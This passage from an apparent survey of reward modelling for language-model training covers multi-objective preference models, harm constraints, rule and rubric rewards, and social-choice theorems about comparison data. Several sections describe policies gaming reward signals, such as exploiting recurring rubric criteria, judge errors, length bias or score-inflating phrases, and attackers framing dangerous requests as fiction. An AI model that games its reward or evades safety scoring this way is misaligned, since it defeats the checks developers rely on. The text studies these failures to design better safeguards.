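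The developers choose each *λ* so that the adjusted rating has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction may not hold for a policy whose answers have moved away from those in the dataset. For instance, if the helpfulness rating rises faster with length among very long answers than among typical ones, the subtraction will be too small for the very long answers.

ArmoRM's features have names, but a person can't easily check the rule that combines them. The gate that sets their weights has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or roughly 6 million fitted parameters, and it produces different weights for every prompt. The person who writes the prompt therefore influences the weights. If an attacker presents a dangerous request as harmless fiction, the gate may give safety little weight.

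Naming a network's outputs also doesn't make the network easy to follow. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for looking inside preference models, compared ArmoRM with a model that outputs a single score. In the single-score model, the gap between a good and a bad answer reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, the gap reached half its final size earlier on average, but where it did so varied much more from one pair of answers to the next.

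### A separate score for harm

Another approach is to separate helpfulness from harm when collecting the data. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to mark each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm, and then to rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. Some of the disagreement in ordinary preference data may therefore come from asking annotators to judge helpfulness and harm together.

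Dai and colleagues train an ordinary preference model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model *C* on the harm data. For a pair in which annotators found *a* more harmful than *b*, the cost model's loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(a)-C(b)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_a\,C(a)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_b\,C(b)\big)$$

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), and *s* is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. The cost therefore has a meaningful zero point, which ordinary preference scores lack, and developers can use it as a limit.

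Dai and colleagues originally aimed to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limit the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. The average can satisfy this limit even when one answer is very harmful. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which is within the limit when the margin is zero.

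Training enforces the limit by scoring each answer as its helpfulness minus *λ* times its cost. *λ* rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is within it. At any moment, therefore, the policy is still optimising a weighted sum. An answer that is 3 points more helpful than a refusal and 3 points higher in cost will outscore it whenever *λ* is below 1. Safe answers to other prompts make this more likely because they lower the average cost, which lets *λ* fall.

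Dai and colleagues found that adjusting *λ* during training balanced the two goals better than any of the seven fixed values they tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100, as judged by GPT-4. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the limit itself. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

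### Rules and rubrics

A judge has to use a lot of discretion to rate something as broad as harmlessness. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 OpenAI study by Mu, Helyar and colleagues, replaces such ratings with yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology". The researchers observed that language models classify such specific statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Rules are also easier to correct than human labels. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies to messages about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Fixing that in human data often means collecting new labels, whereas a developer can edit a rule directly.

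A grader model estimates the probability *φ* that each statement is true of an answer. Depending on whether the prompt calls for a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or compliance, the method uses 20, 23 or 18 features. Most are probabilities of single statements, and the rest combine several statements into classes such as "ideal". The total score adds them to the output of an ordinary preference model trained only on helpfulness:

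$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i$$

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generate four answers to each prompt with known faults. For a prompt that calls for a firm refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. For each pair in which *a* should beat *b*, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

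which is zero once *a* leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model scores bomb-making instructions 3 points above a refusal, the rules must therefore contribute at least 4 points in the other direction. About 300 prompts per category were enough to fit the weights, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

The margin applies only to answers like those in the generated set. Each *φ* lies between 0 and 1, so the weights cap how much the rules can add or subtract, but the helpfulness score has no fixed ceiling. A policy could break the rules and still get a higher total score if it found an answer that the helpfulness model overrates by more than the rules can subtract. The method also has to choose the right set of rules. Human labels agreed with its choice for 90% of the prompts it assigned to firm refusal and 85% of those it assigned to compliance.

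Safety rules can cover thousands of prompts, but a good answer to a medical question depends on that question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model writes the rubric from a reference answer, and a judge then decides whether a new answer meets each criterion. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

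$$r(a)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(a)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a pitfall has a weight of 0.9.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer can miss an essential criterion and still score high. One that never recommends the safe dose but meets every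 other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, while one that applies the formula and recommends the safe dose but meets no other criterion scores 2/5.3, or 0.38.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced the best results overall, and they describe the fixed sums as potentially brittle. A judge that rates the whole answer can treat a missing dose as disqualifying. But developers can no longer tell how much each criterion counts, and knowing that was one of the reasons for using a rubric.

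The weighted sum is still common. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Rubric Dropout*, and point out that a policy can exploit criteria that recur across prompts. For example, it can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that a rubric's phrasing and format can also change the scores a judge gives, because the rubric is written in natural language.

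### Features found in the data

Developers can look for features in the preference data instead of listing them in advance. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) takes the difference between the vectors that a language model computes for the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison, then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction gives one score, and a weighted sum of the scores represents a person's or group's preferences. A small number of comparisons from that person or group is enough to set the weights.

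According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first direction follows the majority preference and the others specialise in different attributes. But the method requires the directions to be at right angles to one another, and human values need not be. A quality such as politeness could be spread over several directions, and one direction could mix several qualities.

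Sparse autoencoders are networks used to find smaller and more specific features. Each one learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each internal state of a language model as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) freezes this dictionary and trains one linear layer on top, so the preference score is a weighted sum of feature activations. *SparseRM* (2025) keeps only the features most relevant to a given preference. For a dataset about truthfulness, its ten leading features included "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement", and four of the ten concerned whether a statement was correct.

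The same technique can audit an existing model. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features inside a preference model, and *IR³* (2026) breaks a score down into feature contributions to show which ones a policy is inflating. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that preference models rely too heavily on unstable features, and uses the feature pattern to detect and correct this reliance without retraining.

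Features learned from preference data can reflect accidental patterns in that data. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did adding a statement that the assistant was wrong and the user right. Web addresses lowered the score, probably because of the training data, in which a reader of the study found 940 comparisons with a web address only in the rejected answer and 199 with one only in the preferred answer. Removing the features identified as responsible often closed only part of the gap in scores, so the list of features was incomplete. The study's author suspected that the model had learned silly features because it was small and trained on poor data, and doubted that a stronger model would have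 the same problems.

Some methods try to exclude such patterns during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a model's internal representation into factors that should determine the score and factors that should not, such as length or style. It is hard to find one division that suits every prompt, because length is irrelevant to a question with a one-word answer but matters when the prompt requests a detailed legal brief.

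### Sums, minimums, vetoes and constraints

The rule for combining feature scores determines whether a high score on one feature can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and a judge scores two answers from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented). A refusal gets 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, while a detailed harmful answer gets 1.0 and 0.2.

| Combination rule | Refusal | Harmful answer | Winner |
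|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 | harmful |
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.30 | 0.20 | refusal |
| Product of the two scores | 0.24 | 0.20 | refusal |
| Veto: zero if harmlessness is below 0.5, otherwise the sum | 0.55 | 0 | refusal |
| Constraint: most helpful answer with harmlessness of at least 0.5 | 0.30 | excluded | refusal |

The weighted sum determines how much helpfulness can make up for a given amount of harm. Here the refusal scores higher if harmlessness has more than 54% of the weight. But the same weights would apply to a chemistry student's question that only sounds dangerous, where a higher weight on harmlessness favours an unnecessary refusal. A gate like ArmoRM's can change the weights from one prompt to the next, but enough helpfulness may still outweigh the harm.

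The minimum stops helpfulness from compensating for harm, but it relies on the two scales being comparable. If the judge gave the harmful answer 0.35 for harmlessness instead of 0.2, that answer's minimum would be 0.35, which beats the refusal's minimum of 0.30 (its helpfulness score). The product would also favour the harmful answer in that case.

A veto or a constraint on each answer avoids this problem, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for falling below the threshold. But both depend heavily on the judge's accuracy near the threshold. If the judge scored the harmful answer at 0.51 for harmlessness, the veto would not apply, and the answer would easily beat the refusal with a weighted sum of about 0.76. A veto can also slow down training. If every answer the policy tries falls below the threshold, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which one came closest to being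 acceptable.

None of the five main designs imposes a strict veto on individual answers. CPM, ArmoRM, the rule-based rewards and the explicit form of rubric scoring all use weighted sums, and *Safe RLHF* constrains only the average across answers. Shan and Shao's survey includes a stricter method for mathematics and code that multiplies the scores of the individual steps, so one very bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Rubric designers could similarly give zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion, which would lower the score of the bicarbonate answer that gives no safe dose from 0.81 to 0.

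### Whether named features make a model harder to exploit

Go and colleagues hoped that a model with only a few fitted weights would pick up fewer accidental patterns. To test this, they trained two compositional models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, used one to select the best of up to 256 answers, and checked whether the other scored the selected answers similarly. The two compositional models' scores stayed similar, while those of two ordinary preference models trained on the same sets diverged. About 500 comparisons were enough to make the compositional models consistent. They also overoptimised less in Go and colleagues' best-of-*n* tests.

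This consistency shows that the weights don't depend much on which comparisons were in the training set. The scores could still be wrong, because both models rely on the same judge and can share its mistakes, just as ensemble members with a common origin can share errors.

Choosing the features in advance should also block some exploits. A phrase such as "Thank you. No problem!" can raise a compositional score only if it improves the judge's rating on one of the named features. It is less clear how much protection comes from having several features, because a prompted judge may be more reliable than a small trained model even with a single question. Go and colleagues used each preference model to pick the best of 16 answers, then asked another language model, Claude 2, to compare that pick with a random answer from the same set. The ordinary preference model's picks won 59% of the time. A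 Flan-T5 judge's picks won 71% of the time when it was asked only about helpfulness, 74% with all 14 features and 75% with the six most important. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore came from the prompted judge. With standard errors of about 3 percentage points, there is little clear evidence that splitting the judgement into features added a further gain.

People can also read the weights and correct them. In the GPT-3.5 version, answer length has a weight of +0.101, and a developer who considers this a bias can set it to zero. But "enough detail" has a weight of 0.235, and ratings of detail probably rise with length, as most of ArmoRM's ratings do. The model would then still reward length to some extent through the detail feature.

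Naming features also makes it easier to see what is missing. None of Go and colleagues' 14 features measures harm, so nothing in their model directly penalises a clear, accurate and detailed answer to a dangerous request. More generally, a policy's score does not fall when it sacrifices a quality that no feature measures, and theorists have proved versions of this result for idealised agents.

Even a well-chosen feature is unreliable if the judge scores it badly. In one example from Go and colleagues, an answer claimed that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 rated its accuracy 0.28 standard deviations above the average training answer, and gave it the same score for detail as a correct answer that named Leonardo. Stronger judges make fewer such mistakes. On Mu and colleagues' hand-labelled test answers, their largest grader classified 94% of statements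 correctly, compared with 44% for the smallest, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. But optimising a policy against a judge exploits whatever errors remain. Yang and colleagues found that a policy's score from its training judge kept rising after its score from a stronger judge had begun to fall.

Adding a harmlessness feature scored by a perfect judge would not ensure that the feature gets enough weight. Logistic regression sets a weight according to how well the feature predicts choices across all the training comparisons. If only one comparison in a hundred involves a dangerous request, harmlessness rarely decides the outcome, so its weight can stay small without making the overall predictions much worse. A developer can see that the weight is small, but can't tell from the comparisons alone that harmlessness should have been a veto.

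## What has been proved

Comparisons leave out whether harmlessness should be a veto, among other things. Theorists have proved what a preference model can learn from comparisons, and what happens when an agent optimises a score that leaves something out. Their proofs assume unlimited data, perfectly measured features or similar idealisations, so how far each proof applies to a trained network depends on which assumptions the network breaks.

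### Why training amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues write *u*(*a*, *z*) for the value of answer *a* in hidden context *z*. Even something as incidental as the day of the week can count as context. In each context, the annotator picks the answer with the higher value and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The preference model never sees *z*. It sees only the share of choices that favour each answer:

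$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_z\big[u(a,z)=u(b,z)\big]$$

The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning against all the answers in the set *A*, where a comparison with itself counts as ½:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The idea of the proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, no small change to any answer's score *r* can reduce the loss further. Setting the derivative to zero gives one equation for each answer *a*:

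$$\sum_{b\in A}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}=\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a* against the whole set, and the right side is the number *a* actually gets, which is its Borda count times the size of the set. Replacing *r*(*a*) on the left with a variable *x* gives the same increasing function of *x* for every answer, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. A penalty on large scores adds another increasing term and leaves the order unchanged.

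The Borda winner can differ from the answer with the highest average value. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, three groups of annotators value three answers as follows:

| Answer | 60% of annotators | 30% | 10% | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| *b* | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| *c* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Answer *a* beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3. Answer *b* beats *a* only 40% of the time but beats *c* 90% of the time, so its count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3. The preference model therefore ranks *b* first, even though *a* has more than twice *b*'s expected utility and would win a majority vote against either *b* or *c*. No three scores can match all three vote shares under the Bradley–Terry formula. The best fit gives *a*, *b* and *c* scores of about 1.03, 1.17 and 0, which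 implies that 46% of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, when 60% do.

The outcome also depends on which answers are in the comparison set. Without *c*, answer *a* would beat *b* 60 to 40. Including *c* helps *b* because *b* beats *c* more often than *a* does, even though nobody is considering *c* as the final answer.

A Borda count replaces each annotator's value for an answer with its rank, meaning the share of answers that the annotator likes less. The 60% who value *a* at 10 contribute no more to its count than they would if they valued it at 3.1, so strong preferences count for less than they would in an average. This is why the Borda count fails the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

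The two rankings agree if hidden context adds independent random noise from the same distribution to every answer. That condition fails when people disagree more about some answers than others, which is what distributional models are supposed to detect.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a small ordinary preference model for the artificial test with options numbered from 0 to 1. In that test, an option at 0.9 is worth 1.8 or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected utility is 0.9, but it has the same Borda count as an option that is always worth 0.4. Even without the theorem's ideal conditions, the model's scores followed the Borda count closely, as the theorem predicts, and departed from expected utility.

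Large preference models compute all answers' scores from shared features instead of setting each score separately, which can make their rankings worse. A Borda count always ranks one answer above another if everyone prefers the first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts proofs that a score restricted to a weighted sum of features can violate even a unanimous preference, however well it is trained. Go and colleagues' compositional model is a weighted sum of 14 features, so the Borda theorem does not protect it from this failure.

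### What comparisons can't reveal

A developer could combine the same vote shares differently. The Copeland rule, for example, ranks answers by how many rivals each beats by majority vote, and would put *a* first in the example above. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparison data contain enough information to apply this rule. But no rule can always find the answer with the highest expected utility from such data, even when there are only two answers.

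Suppose everyone values *a* at 0. In one population, half the annotators value *b* at 3 and half at −1, so *b* is better, with an average value of 1. In another, half value *b* at 1 and half at −3, so *b* is worse, with an average of −1. Annotators in both populations choose *b* half the time. A learning algorithm given only their choices gets identical data from the two populations and must produce the same ranking for both, so its ranking is wrong for at least one.

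This also applies to distributional models that train only on comparisons. Given the 50% split, a model that predicts normal distributions would assign *a* and *b* equal means, which is wrong in both populations. Adding annotators would not fix this, but collecting ratings would, because ordinary regression on ratings recovers each answer's average value, provided that annotators use the rating scale in the same way.

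The proof assumes that annotators always choose the answer they value more, however small the difference. Real people choose less consistently when they care less, so their consistency reveals something about how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much it reveals. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number *β* sets how consistently people pick the answer they value more. At *β* = 5, a person picks that answer 99% of the time if they value the two answers at 1 and 0, and 62% of the time if the values differ by 0.1.

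They measure a method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited data. At *β* = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best possible average. The proof imagines a small minority who value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, and a majority who value that answer at 0 and all the others very slightly. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits 50/50, and nothing in the data singles out the answer that is best on average.

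For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most *D*², which guarantees about 16% of the best average at *β* = 5. This guarantee no longer holds once developers also limit how far the policy may drift from the original one. The distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with *β*. A Bradley–Terry fit is less accurate on pairs that annotators rarely compare, and the drift limit may force the policy to choose between exactly those answers. The bad cases depend on annotators comparing answers very different from the ones the policy usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the policy itself, which is closer to common practice.

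Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting scores, looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the drift limit. Its distortion never exceeds *D*, the best that any method can guarantee without a drift limit.

Recording which comparisons came from the same person supplies some of the missing information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) identifies average utility across user types as the natural target and develops an approximate method that pairs each comparison with another by the same user. But it concludes that learning the right target efficiently requires a separate preference model for each individual, which takes a lot of compute and storage.

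### The incentive to misreport

Annotators who know that training works like a Borda count can gain by lying. In the three-answer example, the 60% who value *a* at 10 end up with *b*, which they value at 3. If some of them claim to prefer *c* to *b*, *b* gets fewer wins and *a* gets as many as before. Once more than a tenth of all annotators lie this way, *a* overtakes *b*.

That lie happens to raise expected utility from 2.8 to 6, but others are destructive. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that estimate each annotator's preferences separately and then choose the policy with the highest average utility. They assume that an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features, as in a compositional model. In one of their examples, annotator 1 cares only about the first of two features and annotator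 2 only about the second:

| | First feature | Second feature | Total utility if both are honest | Total if annotator 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Answer *b* | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Annotator 1 falsely claims to dislike the second feature, giving it a weight of −1. This makes *b* win and raises annotator 1's utility from 0.50 to 0.75. In the worst case, a single annotator can reduce the average utility from near its maximum to almost zero by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that nobody values but on which their favourite answer scores highly.

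A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average utility. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if a strategyproof voting rule doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes, one fixed voter, the dictator, must decide everything. Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the other nine annotators, while another answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. The dictator's choice then achieves an average utility of 0.1 instead of 0.99.

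Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't remove the problem. If each of the ten annotators has a different favourite that nobody else values, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99, the lottery always picks one annotator's favourite over the shared second choice.

Under stronger assumptions, discouraging annotators from lying sacrifices less average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the annotators' weights for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. An annotator whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by claiming a larger weight. With good coverage of the possible answers, the most an annotator can gain by lying roughly halves each time the number of comparisons per annotator quadruples. Average utility also approaches the best possible level as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

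However, this result requires a policy that can adjust every feature independently. Text doesn't allow that, since an answer can't be both as detailed and as short as possible. The method also requires a record of who made each comparison, which the usual hidden-context setting lacks.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, but leave aside the problem of estimating the weights. They prove that holding a separate vote on each choice between two options that the system will face is strategyproof. Only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggerating gains nothing. But this also means that a bare majority with a weak preference outvotes a minority with a strong one. In addition, the proof covers choices between two options, whereas a chatbot chooses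 among a vast number of possible answers.

Some annotators may care about the whole ranking, not just the winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves that, for such annotators, no rule is strategyproof with four or more options if it treats voters equally and respects unanimous rankings. Lederer measures a voter's gain by how much closer the final ranking comes to their true one. Under the Borda count and other rules that award points by position, there is no limit on how many times better off a voter can be by lying than by voting honestly.

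These theorems describe worst cases, in which the liar usually knows what everyone else will report. A paid annotator who sees a few hundred pairs out of a hundred thousand doesn't know this and may not care how the finished chatbot behaves. An organised group with a political or commercial aim is a more realistic concern. The theorems show that some false reports would benefit such a group, but experiments are needed to measure how much false labels damage a trained model.

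### Which answer people disagree about

Siththaranjan and colleagues left open the question of when a distributional model recovers the true spread of scores. Fang and colleagues answer part of it for models that predict a mean and a standard deviation. Comparisons can't determine the zero point or the unit of such a model's scores, because its predicted choices stay the same if every mean shifts by the same constant, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number.

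Their repair is to collect two extra labels for each answer, which record whether its score exceeds a low threshold *τ*₁ and a high threshold *τ*₂. Suppose a share *q*₁ of scores lies above the low threshold and a share *q*₂ above the high one. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and *z*₁ = Φ⁻¹(*q*₁) and *z*₂ = Φ⁻¹(*q*₂), then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

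give the standard deviation and the mean. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of scores exceed the low one but only 50% exceed the high one, then *z*₁ is about 1 and *z*₂ is 0. The mean and the standard deviation are therefore both about 1.

The missing zero point and unit don't affect risk-averse rankings, but they matter when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as blocking every answer that scores below zero. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero point and unit can differ between prompts. Reinforcement learning averages over many prompts, so prompts with a larger unit could have more influence on the policy.

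A more serious ambiguity concerns which of two answers people disagree about. Suppose *a* has a mean of 0.5 and *b* a mean of 0, and their variances add up to 1. The model predicts that 69% of annotators prefer *a*, however the variance is divided:

| Variance of *a* | Variance of *b* | Share preferring *a* | 5% quantile of *a* | 5% quantile of *b* | Risk-averse winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
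| 0.96 | 0.04 | 69% | −1.11 | −0.33 | *b* |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 69% | 0.17 | −1.61 | *a* |

A model could therefore predict the vote on this pair perfectly and still penalise the wrong answer.

Comparing an answer with several others can show whether it is divisive. With *n* answers to a prompt, a model has to find *n* means and *n* standard deviations, less two for the arbitrary zero point and unit, from the vote shares of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three answers give four unknowns but only three vote shares, so it takes at least four answers to have as many vote shares as unknowns. In the artificial test, where distributional models did find the divisive options, every option could be compared with many others. The data behind Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test have only two answers per conversation, so a model trained on them has to infer which answer is divisive from similar answers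 to other prompts. The theorems don't establish how well a language model does this.

Anchor labels would also resolve this ambiguity, because they determine each answer's spread independently of the other answers. This may be a better reason to collect them than the missing unit. But the proof requires the share of the population that would place an answer above each threshold, and Fang and colleagues don't collect that. They take one overall score for each answer, either from another preference model or from a weighted sum of ratings, and check which thresholds it exceeds. If annotators are split over an answer but its overall score is high, both labels are "above". The model then learns from the anchors how its label source scores answers, which needn't match how people differ.

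Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimated means and spreads approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Their theorem covers smooth functions fitted within a restricted family. It assumes that the true distributions are normal, which excludes distributions with two peaks, and it doesn't cover the gradient-based training of a large language model.

### Optimising a score that omits features

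A compositional model's list of features may be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when an agent optimises a score that counts only some of the things people care about. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world has several features, and people always prefer more of each one.
- Resources are limited, and every feature uses some of them, so at some point raising one feature means lowering another.
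- Each feature has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The score counts only some of the features and rises with each feature it counts.

If optimisation settles on a state that maximises the score, every feature the score omits is at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature the score includes. This would raise the score, so the score could not have been at its maximum.

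Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their score counts only the first two. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the best state gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of the two counted features instead gives those two 7.1 each and the others zero, for a total of 14.1.

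Whether optimising a proxy score leaves people worse off than before depends on where the system started. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, and a score that counts only happiness. Full optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. This is a loss if both began at 3, for a total of 6, but a small gain if both began at 2, for a total of 4.

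Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that optimisation can push true utility below any given level. It holds if an omitted feature can fall far enough and the problem meets a technical condition called compactness. Compactness requires the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach a given level of utility to form a closed and bounded set, even ignoring the features' minimums. Neth objects that the result guarantees harm only when the minimums are low enough, which they may not be. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although the score in the two-feature example would still favour the wrong state if utility had one. The weaker theorem about omitted features doesn't depend on compactness.

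How well the result applies to a chatbot depends on whether the omitted feature conflicts with those the score includes. Harmlessness conflicts with usefulness when a user asks for help with a crime, since each extra useful detail makes the answer more dangerous. A policy that fully optimised Go and colleagues' score, which omits harm, would therefore give such details despite the danger. Correct spelling, by contrast, rarely conflicts with accuracy, so a score that omitted it might do no damage.

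Developers also stop real policies well short of the maximum by limiting how far the policies drift or how many answers they sample. The theorem describes only the end point and does not give the rate at which the omitted features decline. It also assumes that the score stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they revise the score as the state of the world changes, so a developer who adds a missing criterion between training rounds may avoid the predicted outcome.

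An ordinary preference model can also omit features, and the same theorem then applies to it. A complete list of features would not make a compositional score safe to optimise, because the theorem assumes perfect measurement of every feature that counts, and real judges make mistakes.

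## Comparison with repeated human ratings

Researchers can check a predicted spread most directly where several people rated the same item. Wang and colleagues checked their diffusion model this way, using the individual ratings in HelpSteer2 (here scored from 0 to 4) and the four votes on each pair in MultiPref.

### How much raters differ

| Dataset and question | Clear disagreement | Ratings in separate clusters |
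|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 43% (ratings span two or more points) | 28% |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 42% (same) | 28% |
| MultiPref, overall preference | 46% (opposite verdicts) | 37% |
| MultiPref, helpfulness | 43% (same) | 34% |

Part of the spread in ratings comes from how people use a scale. A generous rater might give two answers 4 and 3, and a strict rater might give them 2 and 1. Their ratings of each answer differ by two points, but both prefer the first. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in only 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, though they also left out pairs where every preference was slight. A model that learns its spreads from ratings will include these differences in generosity, even though they don't affect which answer a rater prefers.

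Raters also contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. If four people held identical views on a set of equally hard yes-or-no questions, and each gave a different answer on a quarter of repeats, they would still split on 47% of the questions, about as often as MultiPref's annotators did. MultiPref's splits are probably not all accidental, since Zhang and colleagues found sensible reasons for most of those they read. But one vote from each of four people isn't enough to tell whether they hold different views or share a view and answer inconsistently.

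### Disagreement as a warning of harm

MultiPref's annotators were unanimous in 87% of their harmlessness comparisons. This is only weak evidence against defences that rely on disagreement to flag harm, because many of these pairs probably contain no harmful answer, and annotators who see two harmless answers will agree that neither is worse. Such defences depend on how often annotators split when one answer is harmful, which an average over all pairs doesn't show.

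If people agree about harm, their harmlessness ratings for a harmful answer have a low mean and a narrow spread. A separate harm score, like the one in *Safe RLHF*, would then catch the answer without relying on disagreement. A dataset of overall judgments is more worrying if nearly everyone favours a harmful answer for its detail. That answer would get a high mean and a narrow spread, so risk-averse scoring would not stop it. The spread that Siththaranjan and colleagues used against jailbreaks came from mixing two labelling instructions, so it would have appeared even if annotators had agreed perfectly under each one.

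When annotators disagree, safety is seldom the reason. Zhang and colleagues sampled cases of disagreement from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. Format contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, and length contributed to more than format in both datasets. A penalty on disagreement would therefore fall mostly on answers whose length or format some people dislike.

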